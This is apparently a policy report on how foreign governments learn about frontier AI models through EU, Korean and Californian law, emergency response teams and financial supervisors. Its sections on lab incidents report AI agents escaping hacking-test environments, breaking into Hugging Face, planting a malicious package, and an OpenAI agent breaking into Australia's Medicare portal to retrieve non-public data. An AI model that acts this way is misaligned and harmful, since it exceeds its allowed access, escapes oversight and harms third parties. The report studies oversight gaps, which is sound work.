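The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic also raises the question of whether the Act covers models that a lab has not released. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model in SpringLex's *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models* also excludes models used only for such work. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory. An accidental escape does not fit that definition well.

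The Commission told Soares that labs' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. The Act's notification rule supports this reading. A lab must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold for the strictest rules, which can happen long before release. That duty would make little sense if the law didn't cover unreleased models. But Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built on concepts such as placing a model on the market, and that experts have reached no clear consensus.

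The Commission's case is probably stronger for a model that the lab already sells or later releases than for one that never leaves the lab, because the lab has to show that it managed the risks of a model it releases. Both companies answered the October requests anyway, so the Commission may get much of what it wants before any court rules on the question. A demand for the weights of an unreleased model would be more likely to end up in court.

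### Models that labs keep out of Europe

The rules cover companies that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to a European Commission Q&A page. If a lab sells a model only in the United States and Asia, the Act gives the AI Office no clear right to information about it, even if criminals could use the model against European hospitals.

The Act also counts a model as placed on the EU market if a company supplies it free of charge in the course of business. Anthropic may therefore have placed Mythos on the market in June by giving it to organisations in Germany, France and other member states. Fable 5 is on general sale and shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, so the AI Office could more simply ask about that model. Anthropic would struggle to justify limiting its answer to what Fable's filters let through.

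### When the host state forbids disclosure

China's Data Security Law already forbids anyone in the country to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without official approval. This probably covers requests from the AI Office. The United States has no general ban of this kind, but it could impose one for a particular model as quickly as it issued the June export order. A lab would then have to break American law to comply with a European demand for access.

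The AI Act contains no exemption for that situation. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court took a similar position with the roles reversed, holding that a French law against disclosure did not stop American courts from ordering a French company to produce evidence. But a lab whose managers face prison at home will probably obey its host state and risk the fine in Europe. If it had applied for an American licence and been turned down, it could argue that it was neither negligent nor defiant, and that any fine should be small.

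The Code of Practice already allows for this to some extent by letting signatories redact a Model Report where national security law requires it. They would probably redact the results of the classified American hacking tests ordered in June. Documents already in Europe are safer, because the American government can order a lab to stop sending more but can't easily take back the copy that the lab's EU representative holds. The AI Office therefore has good reason to ask for documents routinely, before there is a dispute.

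### When a lab would rather leave

If the lab with €40 billion in turnover earned a fifth of it in the EU, it would make little sense to give up that €8 billion a year to avoid a single fine of up to €1.2 billion. Leaving would not cancel the fine either, since the Commission has five years to punish past conduct. But if a small country with the same law brought in 0.5% of the lab's turnover, or €200 million a year, the lab might well give that up rather than hand over source code it considers worth billions. These shares are invented, but they show why a small country cannot copy the EU's law and expect the same answers.

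Even in a large market, a lab can withhold one model without leaving. In 2024 Meta kept its new image-processing Llama models out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. The Commission's strongest sanction, ordering a model off the market, would also deprive Europeans of the product. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a lab can reply that it has shut the model down and is using a different one. The Commission might then have to start its questions again.

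### South Korea's domestic representative

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also covers conduct abroad that affects people in the country. A foreign AI company without an address in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it is large enough, for example if it has annual revenue of 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) or averages a million daily users in Korea.

For the largest models, the representative submits the results of the lab's own safety work to the science ministry, including how the lab assessed and reduced risks. The threshold is 10²⁶ computing operations in training, ten times the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand records. It can also send officials into a company's premises, which the AI Act does not allow. But they can enter only premises in Korea, where they are unlikely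 to find a lab's weights or test logs. The ministry also lacks the Commission's power to evaluate a model.

A company that fails to appoint a representative faces a fine of at most 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The maximum EU fine for the lab with €40 billion in turnover is tens of thousands of times higher. The Korean rule therefore mostly gives the ministry a contact and prevents a lab from claiming that a letter never arrived. The threat of a fine adds almost nothing to the credibility of the lab's reply.

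### What foreign governments can learn from California's law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. Some of the documents it requires are public, so foreign governments can read them as easily as California officials can.

Each of these labs must publish a safety framework and follow it. If it changes the framework significantly, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This partly solves the unexplained revisions that Stelling and colleagues found. With each new model, the lab must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

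The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the lab made them reasonably and in good faith. Only California's attorney general can sue. A foreign government that found evidence against a published claim could send that evidence to the attorney general but could not force a lawsuit.

California's SB 53 requires AI labs to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Labs must also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, usually every three months. The state's public records law does not cover these reports. Officials may pass incident reports on to the governor, state legislators, other state agencies and the federal government, but SB 53 does not mention foreign governments. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary of the incidents, anonymised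 and combined. A foreign regulator might learn from it how many incidents there were, but probably not which models were involved or whether anyone in its country was affected.

Even the confidential reports will leave out many incidents that matter abroad. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. It also counts cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so unless it involved that sort of deception, OpenAI probably did not have to report it to California. A year with no incidents in the state's summary would therefore be weak evidence that nothing serious had happened.

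The internal-use summaries may be the most useful of these documents to a foreign regulator, because they cover models that no customer has yet seen. California will not publish them, but anyone who reads the law knows that they should exist. The AI Office could request them from a lab under Article 91 if it needed them to judge compliance, although the lab might object that the models were still in research. A government without such a power can still ask for the summaries by name, and a refusal would at least show that the lab had chosen not to share them.

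## Vulnerability and incident reports through emergency response teams

Governments also learn about foreign models from warnings about software flaws and break-ins. Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) have passed such warnings across borders for more than thirty years, mostly without treaties or court orders. In 2026 they had to deal with both flaws found by AI models and break-ins carried out by AI models, and they were much better prepared for the flaws.

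### How a warning crosses a border

Many national CERTs belong to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a global association founded in 1990. It has more than 700 member teams from governments, companies and universities in over 100 countries. Through FIRST, a team in Nairobi knows whom to call at an American software company at any hour, and both teams follow the same confidentiality rules, though FIRST cannot order anyone to share information.

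The best known of those rules is the Traffic Light Protocol. The sender puts one of five labels on a message to limit who else may see it.

| Label | Who may see the message |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the people it was sent to |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it to protect themselves |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
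| CLEAR | Anyone |

The Department of Home Affairs' *MediSecure Cyber Security Incident*, a report on a data theft that affected about 12.9 million Australians, carries the CLEAR label. A warning about an unfixed flaw would usually have a stricter label. If a lab warned a national CERT under RED about a flaw in hospital software, the official who read the message could not tell the hospitals, but under AMBER the CERT could warn the hospitals it serves. The labels have no legal force of their own, but a team that ignores them will probably get fewer warnings.

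The EU has added some legal duties to this system. National teams, which EU law calls CSIRTs, work together in the CSIRTs network, and ENISA runs its secretariat. Under the NIS2 Directive, hospitals, power companies and other important organisations must report serious incidents to their own country's authorities. If an incident affects several member states, those authorities must inform the other affected states and ENISA. These reports depend on the victim noticing the incident.

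Software flaws usually go through coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, and both keep it secret until a fix exists or an agreed deadline passes. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws, normally allows 90 days. The secrecy protects users from attackers, but it also keeps most governments uninformed. In June 2017 Google researchers told Intel and other chipmakers about Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that affected most modern processors. Intel told some large customers, reportedly including Chinese companies, but even the US government's CERT, in Intel's home country, learned of the flaws only when they became public in January 2018.

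A published fix protects only those who install it. Chatham House recalls the worm that disrupted English hospitals in 2017 and hit more than 200,000 computers worldwide. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw the worm used two months before the attack. Cyber Daily reported that in June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, told organisations to patch faster because AI was shortening the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack.

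### One flaw, from an AI model to a foreign CERT

An early case shows how little of a model's work reaches a CERT. In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan used o3, an OpenAI model, to examine the part of the Linux operating system that shares files over a network. He first tested whether o3 could find a flaw he already knew about, and it did in 8 of 100 attempts. When he gave it much more code, it found that flaw only once in 100 attempts, but one of its other reports described a flaw he had not known about.

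Heelan reported the new flaw to the Linux developers, who fixed it. In May 2025 they published it under the number CVE-2025-37899 in the worldwide catalogue of known flaws. Companies that distribute Linux then passed the fix on to their users. A CERT in Lisbon could read the catalogue entry, work out which Portuguese organisations ran the affected versions and tell them to update.

The entry describes the error and the repair but doesn't mention o3. The CERT could do its job without knowing that an AI model had found the flaw. But if Portugal wanted to know what o3 could do, it needed the success rates, the number of false alarms and how much help the model got. Heelan published these on his blog, though he had no obligation to.

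Even when newer models find more serious flaws, the flaws alone don't show how capable the models are. In October 2026, according to Information Age, researchers outside Australia used AI to find flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and several Australian government sites went offline for urgent patching. Australia learned that it had to repair its sites at once, but it could not tell from the flaws alone whether the AI had found them in an afternoon or after months of expert guidance, or how many more it might find.

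### What a count of published flaws leaves out

The number of flaws that CERTs announce gives a government an unreliable measure of AI's hacking ability. Coordinated disclosure holds most announcements back until a repair is ready, so the count depends heavily on how fast people can fix the flaws. Suppose a model finds 1,000 flaws a month and the software's makers can repair 200. CERTs will announce about 200 a month, and they would still announce about 200 if a better model found 5,000. This was roughly the situation in June, when Anthropic said that checking and repairing the flaws found by Glasswing partners had become the bottleneck.

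Counts of warnings have a similar weakness. The Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency responsible for the country's cyber defence, issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, 80% more than the year before, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). Attackers using AI may have caused much of the rise, but the agency may also have become better at spotting attacks or quicker to warn people.

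Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method can give a rough estimate of how many flaws nobody has found yet. Suppose two labs search the same program separately. The first finds 60 flaws, the second finds 50, and 10 are on both lists. The first lab found 10 of the second lab's 50, or 20%. If it found 20% of all the flaws in the program, there are

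60 × 50 / 10 = 300

flaws in total. Together the labs have found 100 different ones, which leaves about 200.

The method assumes that a flaw found in one search is no more likely than any other to be found in the second. AI models with similar training probably notice the same easy flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If 30 flaws were on both lists, the formula would give a total of 100, with only 20 still to find, even if hundreds of harder ones remained. A government should therefore give a low estimate much less weight than a high one.

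A foreign CERT cannot calculate this from public announcements, because it doesn't see the unpublished flaws and often doesn't know who found the published ones. But it could ask two labs for the three numbers without asking for details of any flaw. A lab would have trouble arguing that the numbers alone help attackers.

### What the EU's Cyber Resilience Act adds

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to makers of hardware and software sold in the EU, wherever they are based. Under the Act's timetable, the reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, and most other requirements follow on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers report to a national CSIRT and to ENISA through a single online platform. The first two deadlines run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the vulnerability or incident.

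| | Flaw that attackers are exploiting | Severe incident affecting a product's security |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix is available | One month after the fuller notification |

The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The CSIRT that gets the report normally passes it to its counterparts in other member states where the product is available, but can delay this for security reasons.

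The Act covers only a small part of what AI models find. A manufacturer must report a flaw once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. If Mythos finds 400 flaws in a company's product and nobody has exploited them, the company can repair them without reporting any. Only the maker of the flawed product has this duty, so a lab whose model breaks into someone else's software doesn't have to report it under this rule. The software's maker might not have to report it either, because it is unclear whether an AI agent that broke in while trying to finish a research task is a "malicious actor".

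Governments have good reasons not to require more. While the EU was negotiating the Act in 2023, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that a government store of unpatched flaws would attract spies and tempt intelligence services to use it. Since 2021, China has required manufacturers to report flaws to a ministry within 48 hours, even if nobody has exploited them. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were benefiting from this rule. Making labs report every flaw their models found would create a much larger store. Governments could reduce that danger by asking for totals instead of technical details.

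The EU's action plan on AI and cybersecurity, presented on 7 July 2026, did not fill these gaps. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) describes a plan that consists mostly of recommendations and relies on negotiated access to American models such as Mythos. Recommendations may help member states prepare, but they don't oblige a lab to tell a CERT what its model has found.

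### Break-ins during the labs' own tests

In July 2026, several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, escaped a test environment where OpenAI was measuring their hacking ability and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, the intrusion lasted for days, and OpenAI noticed it only well after it was over and the FBI had been alerted.

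OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, according to *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, an analysis by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore. Three days later, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice about it for businesses and government bodies. A foreign agency can therefore act within days once a lab has made an incident public.

Other labs soon reported incidents too. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had entered real organisations' systems during hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software repository. People in any country might download such a package, so a lab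 may not know which governments to warn.

Meta's case became public in August through CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had gained access to three companies. Both labs confirmed the incidents. By then, OpenAI had found a break-in at a foreign government's website.

### The Medicare breach

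OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time (still 18 June in California, the date some accounts give), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers the insurance scheme. According to Information Age, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and it retrieved both public and non-public data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the portal's contents as non-sensitive statistics on matters such as spending, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

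It took 97 days for the Australian public to find out.

| Period | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI had not yet documented the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew, but had not told Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | Services Australia had OpenAI's email, but the prime minister's office did not know |
| 19 to 24 September | 5 | The prime minister's office knew, but the public did not |

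After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed billions of earlier training and evaluation runs and found the Medicare breach, which it had documented by 12 August at the latest. The company says it then wanted to finish investigating so it could give the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

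A company may reasonably want to check its facts before telling a government that it has been hacked. But OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later, as the Cyber Resilience Act requires of manufacturers. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September and later said that Altman had not mentioned the breach.

OpenAI finally wrote to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday and described a "security vulnerability". Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email almost 36 hours later, on Friday afternoon. They began testing the claim on Monday, confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September, and told the Australian Signals Directorate the same day. The email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Services Australia did not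 contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.

OpenAI had reported a break-in as if it were an ordinary software flaw, which may be why the report took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A better route already existed, since the Australian Signals Directorate takes reports of cyber incidents at any hour. But OpenAI still caused most of the delay. Even if Services Australia had read the email at once and called the prime minister, the government would have learned of the breach 83 days after it happened.

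The government also had to rely on OpenAI to learn the extent of the breach. When Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, three other government systems were potentially compromised (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). By early October, OpenAI had notified Australia about a sixth government site. The company's records showed the agencies which servers to examine.

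### Whether any law required OpenAI to tell Australia

No existing reporting rule clearly required OpenAI to tell the Australian government about the breach. Under the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53, labs report incidents to the AI Office or to California, not to the country affected. The Cyber Resilience Act had not yet taken effect when OpenAI discovered the breach, and it would have put any reporting duty on the maker of the flawed software.

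Australian reporting laws mostly cover the organisation that suffers a breach. Operators of critical infrastructure must report serious cyber incidents within 12 or 72 hours, depending on the impact. The Privacy Act requires organisations to report certain leaks of personal information they hold. Lawmakers assumed that intruders would try not to get caught, so they had little reason to consider what an intruder should do if it discovers that it has broken into someone else's system.

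International law may require the host state to warn other countries of dangers it knows about. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to British warships because it must have known about a minefield in its waters and had not warned them. By analogy, the US government might have to warn Australia if it knew that an American company's AI agent had broken into an Australian system. Governments disagree about whether such a duty binds them in cyberspace. The duty would also not help if the lab had not told its own government.

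Criminal law is also hard to apply, because Australia's main hacking offences depend on intent, and OpenAI says the breach was unintentional. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

### What Australia did next

Albanese's department began a rapid review on the day he announced the breach. The review's *Terms of Reference* covered reporting rules, AI companies' duty to notify the government, and whether existing penalties were enough to deter such incidents. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which promised stronger safeguards and help with Australia's cyber defences. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again before a parliamentary committee on 6 October.

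The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Accepting it commits the government only to considering such reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date.

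The ministers went further in their own announcement, which said they plan to legislate in 2027 for a regulator that could penalise labs for failing to report cyber incidents "rapidly" or refusing independent checks of their models. The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm. Prosecutors could then charge a lab without proving that anyone there had intended a break-in.

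The government has not released the review, apparently for national security reasons. Marles said it showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections", but Services Australia learned of the breach only from OpenAI's email.

A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay in warning Australia. If OpenAI had been required to warn the government within 72 hours of 12 August, Australia would have heard 57 days after the breach instead of 83. The first 54 days passed before OpenAI had documented what its agent had done. To shorten that period, a law would have to make labs monitor their agents while they work, or at least review the records soon afterwards. Otherwise, a lab that checks less carefully will have fewer incidents to report.

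Australia's regulator will also need a way to check a lab that reports nothing. At the October hearing, Anthropic said it had reviewed its own transcripts and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Agencies can search their server logs for unexplained visitors, but the logs may not show that a visitor was an AI agent or which lab was running it. Someone outside Anthropic would also have to search the transcripts to confirm the company's statement.

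## What financial authorities learn and share

OpenAI's warning to Services Australia went to an inbox for tips from the public. Financial authorities were much better connected. About a week after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, central bankers from the largest economies were discussing it at long-planned meetings.

Many financial authorities belong to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis to watch for risks that cross borders. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions, and reaches about 70 more through regional groups. Its members were used to exchanging confidential information about banks, and often supervise different parts of the same bank. The European Central Bank (ECB), for example, oversees about 111 large eurozone banks, and National Technology's *ECB presses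 banks over AI-driven cybersecurity risks* notes that these include the European arms of American banks like JPMorgan Chase. JPMorgan was one of the first organisations to get Mythos. The ECB could therefore question a bank whose parent company had used the model, without going through Anthropic.

### What the FSB asked and heard

In April the FSB began gathering what its members knew about Mythos. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada and head of the FSB's main committee for monitoring risks, said the FSB would share it "so that everybody is working with the right information". Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic's Mythos* describes concern at the time that having so little access to the model put financial systems outside the United States at a disadvantage.

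Sharing information in this way is useful only if some members have evidence of their own. Otherwise, a regulator may hear Anthropic's account from several colleagues and mistake it for several pieces of evidence. The invented regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, and should lower that estimate to 21% when the lab calls the model safe. If three foreign central banks each pass on the lab's assurance and the regulator counts them as three independent statements, the estimate falls to about 10%. It should still be 21%, because all three banks are repeating one statement. Repeating an alarming claim can likewise push the estimate too high.

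In a speech in April, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, said Anthropic "may have found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open". In May he asked the company to brief the FSB's members directly. The Financial Times reported on 18 May that Anthropic would tell G20 finance ministries and central banks about weaknesses Mythos had found in the financial system.

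No published account confirms that the briefing took place. The headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board* suggests it was under way, but the article describes only preparations and gives no date. FSB members discussed frontier models in London on 1 June, but the FSB's (2026) summary of that meeting does not mention a presentation by Anthropic. Anthropic had agreed to Bailey's request, so it may well have briefed members in private.

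If Anthropic did brief the FSB, it probably kept to generalities. National Technology describes the promised briefings as "high-level", and FStech's *Anthropic to brief financial watchdog on AI cyber risks* lists China among the countries represented on the FSB. Anthropic could hardly have described unrepaired flaws in American payment systems to a body that includes China. A few weeks later, the US government gave the danger that Chinese military intelligence would exploit Anthropic's models as a reason for its export order.

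Most members could not have run Mythos to check what they heard. British officials could ask AISI, and American officials could ask the government agencies in contact with Anthropic. The Next Web reported that Japan's largest banks had received the model by mid-May, so Japanese supervisors could ask those banks. Other members could read AISI's published results, but these did not show how many flaws the model had found in software that banks use.

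### Bailey's letter to the G20

On 31 August Bailey wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors that cyber risk was the most immediate concern about frontier AI. According to The National (2026), he added that many countries still lacked procedures to control how labs build and release such models. He asked governments to make safe and responsible release a priority, according to the FSB (2026).

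Bailey also told banks and their technology suppliers to prepare for disruption at several firms at once, and to be able to rebuild their most important systems from "bare metal", meaning on empty machines (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). This advice makes sense whether or not Anthropic's claims about Mythos are exactly right, because a bank that can rebuild its systems is safer against any attacker.

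The FSB's summary of the letter lists no request for labs to give supervisors test results or access to models. The FSB could not have compelled labs to provide these, because it works through recommendations that its members choose whether to carry out.

*FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that in October the Financial Stability Board (FSB) delivered a final set of good practices for financial firms that adopt AI, and said safe adoption would stay on its agenda next year. Ho Hern Shin of Singapore's central bank, who led the work, said the practices were meant to help firms "navigate their AI adoption responsibly" (RegTech Analyst, *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions*, 2026). A bank might consult them before giving an AI model customer data, but they are of little use for judging how a model could harm a bank that never bought it.

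### The ECB's demands on banks

In May the ECB called the banks it supervises to an urgent meeting about Mythos and similar models. It planned to encourage American banks that had access to the models to share their findings with European banks that did not have access. Published accounts do not show whether any American bank did so.

Some findings reached the ECB anyway. At the time of the meeting, Frank Elderson, vice-chair of its supervisory board, told the Financial Times that banks using Mythos had found scores of vulnerabilities, and also that the model could combine several lesser flaws into a serious threat. Even a bank without access can act on the second finding. Many security teams rank flaws one at a time and leave the minor ones for later, which is riskier if an attacker's model can link them. Elderson also warned that attackers might now need only about 30 minutes to work out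 from a published patch which flaw it repairs. He called the lack of European access "unfortunate" but "not an excuse for inaction".

On 7 July Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, wrote to the chief executives of the banks the ECB supervises. In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), she formally required each bank to submit a plan by 31 October for patching faster, detecting attacks sooner, checking its suppliers and replacing outdated systems. She relied on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on how financial firms manage risks from their computer systems. To free up staff, she postponed an annual questionnaire on computer risks from September to February.

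The demand covered the European units of JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley (Pape 2026, *ECB tells banks*). The European arm of at least one Project Glasswing member therefore had to explain its defences to the ECB. But Buch's letter does not mention Mythos or Anthropic, and a bank could submit a complete plan without saying what any model had found. The supervisors would have to ask about that separately when they discussed the plan with the bank.

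On 9 November the ECB told eurozone finance ministers that it was assessing the plans and would pass on good practices, according to its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026). Buch said on 7 December that the work was continuing, according to EconoTimes, *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026).

The ECB's latest annual review had already found deficiencies in computer security and related systems at 92% of the banks, according to *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026). AISI's tests had not shown how Mythos would fare against well-defended networks. To judge the danger to its banks, a government needs to know about both the model and the defences, and the ECB had far better evidence about the defences than about the model.

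Supervisors also have a good reason not to publish everything they know. The European Systemic Risk Board is an EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system. In June it raised its assessment of cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe", according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). It warned that customers might rush to withdraw money from banks, or even countries, that they see as less secure. A published list of banks that Mythos could break into might start a run before anyone attacked.

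### The Bank of England and the Federal Reserve

The Bank of England relied more on discussion. In May it issued a joint statement with the finance ministry and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct. They said that frontier models could already hack better than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost, as Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported. They probably drew on AISI's tests rather than only repeating what Anthropic had told them.

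Canepa reports in *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences* that in July Bailey called the ECB's letter "sensible" but said the Bank of England's own approach was "not about issuing edicts". He wanted people to meet and share what they knew about vulnerabilities. One place to do this is the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, where British authorities and financial firms work together on such problems. The group had published guidance on frontier AI by June, months before the eurozone banks' plans were due.

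Voluntary discussion, the British approach, can reveal problems that a bank's lawyers would remove from a written plan. But a bank with poor defences can stay quiet in a meeting, whereas the ECB required every bank it supervises to answer by a deadline. The British approach works better when the government has its own tests of the model to bring to the meeting.

In April the US Federal Reserve and the Treasury called in the heads of the largest American banks to warn them about Anthropic's Mythos AI. Yet the Fed itself had no access to Mythos for at least three months, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). In July its new chairman, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate, "We are not the deciders as to who has access," and said he was asking for access on behalf of the Fed and other institutions.

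Being in the same country as Anthropic had not given the Fed a way to test Mythos itself. A supervisor in Frankfurt who asked the Fed about the model in June would therefore have received information that the Fed had obtained from banks, Anthropic or other agencies.

In a speech on the day of the ECB's letter, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, called for "a lighter supervisory and regulatory touch" on lower-risk uses of AI. She spoke mainly about how banks adopt AI, so the speech is weak evidence about how seriously the Fed takes attacks on banks. But it suggests that foreign supervisors should not expect the Fed to demand plans like the ECB's and share the results.

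### The path of one finding

Suppose an American bank uses Mythos to scan a payments program it bought from another company and finds a serious flaw. Several French banks run the same program, but the finding might not get from the American bank to a supervisor in Europe.

Contracts are the first possible obstacle. The program's licence may forbid the bank from telling anyone except the supplier about flaws, and Anthropic's terms may limit what Glasswing members can say about the model. These terms could stop the bank from telling a French competitor, but they are much less likely to keep the finding from the bank's own supervisor, because American bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records.

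The American supervisor may then share the finding with the ECB but does not have to. US law allows bank regulators to share what they learn with foreign supervisors if doing so serves bank supervision and does not prejudice American interests, and if the information stays confidential. If the White House considered the finding sensitive, the regulator could refuse by citing American interests.

The bank could also tell the ECB directly, through its European subsidiary. American secrecy rules cover what examiners write about a bank, so the bank would need permission to share an examination report that discussed the flaw. The rules do not normally cover records the bank made for its own business, such as its scan results. The ECB can demand information from the subsidiary, but the subsidiary may not be able to supply the results if only the parent company in New York has them.

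Export rules restrict the description of a flaw less than the model that found it. The June order restricted access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but didn't cover conversations about what a model had discovered. In the order's first two weeks, nobody at the American bank could have run Mythos 5 to check a finding, but a French engineer there could still have read about the flaw. Separate American controls on hacking technology exempt the disclosure of vulnerabilities to people who repair them or coordinate repairs. Telling the ECB might fit that exemption if the ECB was helping to organise the repair. Working attack code would be better proof of the flaw, but the bank's lawyers would be more nervous about sending it.

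Once the ECB knows about the flaw, EU secrecy law limits what it can tell the French banks. It can normally pass on confidential information about a bank only in a summary that doesn't identify the bank. It might tell the French banks to check their payments software urgently, without saying who found the flaw or how.

To get the flaw fixed, the American bank would do better to tell the software's maker, which can send every customer a patch. Going through supervisors is more useful for learning about the model. The ECB could ask how much code the bank scanned, how many alarms were false and how much human help the model needed. It could also ask what Mythos added to the bank's existing tools. For example, if an older scanner found 30 real flaws and Mythos found 90, including 25 of the same ones, then Mythos found 65 that the scanner missed. The bank could report these numbers without describing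 any of the flaws.

Similar answers from several banks would be better evidence than several accounts of one Anthropic briefing, because each bank would have tested Mythos on different code. A bank also has less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate how good the model is, though it may hesitate to criticise a company that can take away its early access.

### FS-ISAC and warnings between banks

Banks can also warn one another through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), a non-profit that began in the United States in 1999 and has members in dozens of countries. If a bank in New York sees a new kind of attack, it can alert other members, anonymously if it prefers, and a member bank in Madrid can check its own systems for the same signs.

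DORA expressly allows financial firms in the EU to share information about cyber threats within trusted groups, but they must tell their supervisors that they belong to one. Supervisors do not automatically see what members share, which probably makes banks more candid about their weaknesses. FS-ISAC launched a separate forum for central banks and supervisors in 2018.

Some of FS-ISAC's work on AI has reached European supervisors. An annex to Buch's letter recommends 13 documents to banks, all of them guidance on defence and security. Two are FS-ISAC advisories on flaws found with AI, one of them about suppliers, and others come from cyber agencies in Singapore, Canada, Australia and Britain. The list includes no lab system cards or AISI evaluations, though evidence of what the models can do could help a bank decide how much to spend on patching.

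### Whether labs count as critical suppliers

Outside suppliers were involved in about 20% of major cyber incidents at eurozone banks, according to EconoTimes. DORA therefore lets EU financial regulators oversee some technology suppliers directly. They designate a supplier as critical if many financial firms depend on it and would struggle to replace it. They can then demand documents, question staff and inspect premises, including those outside the EU if the supplier consents and the host state does not object. The AI Act gives the European Commission no comparable right to visit a lab.

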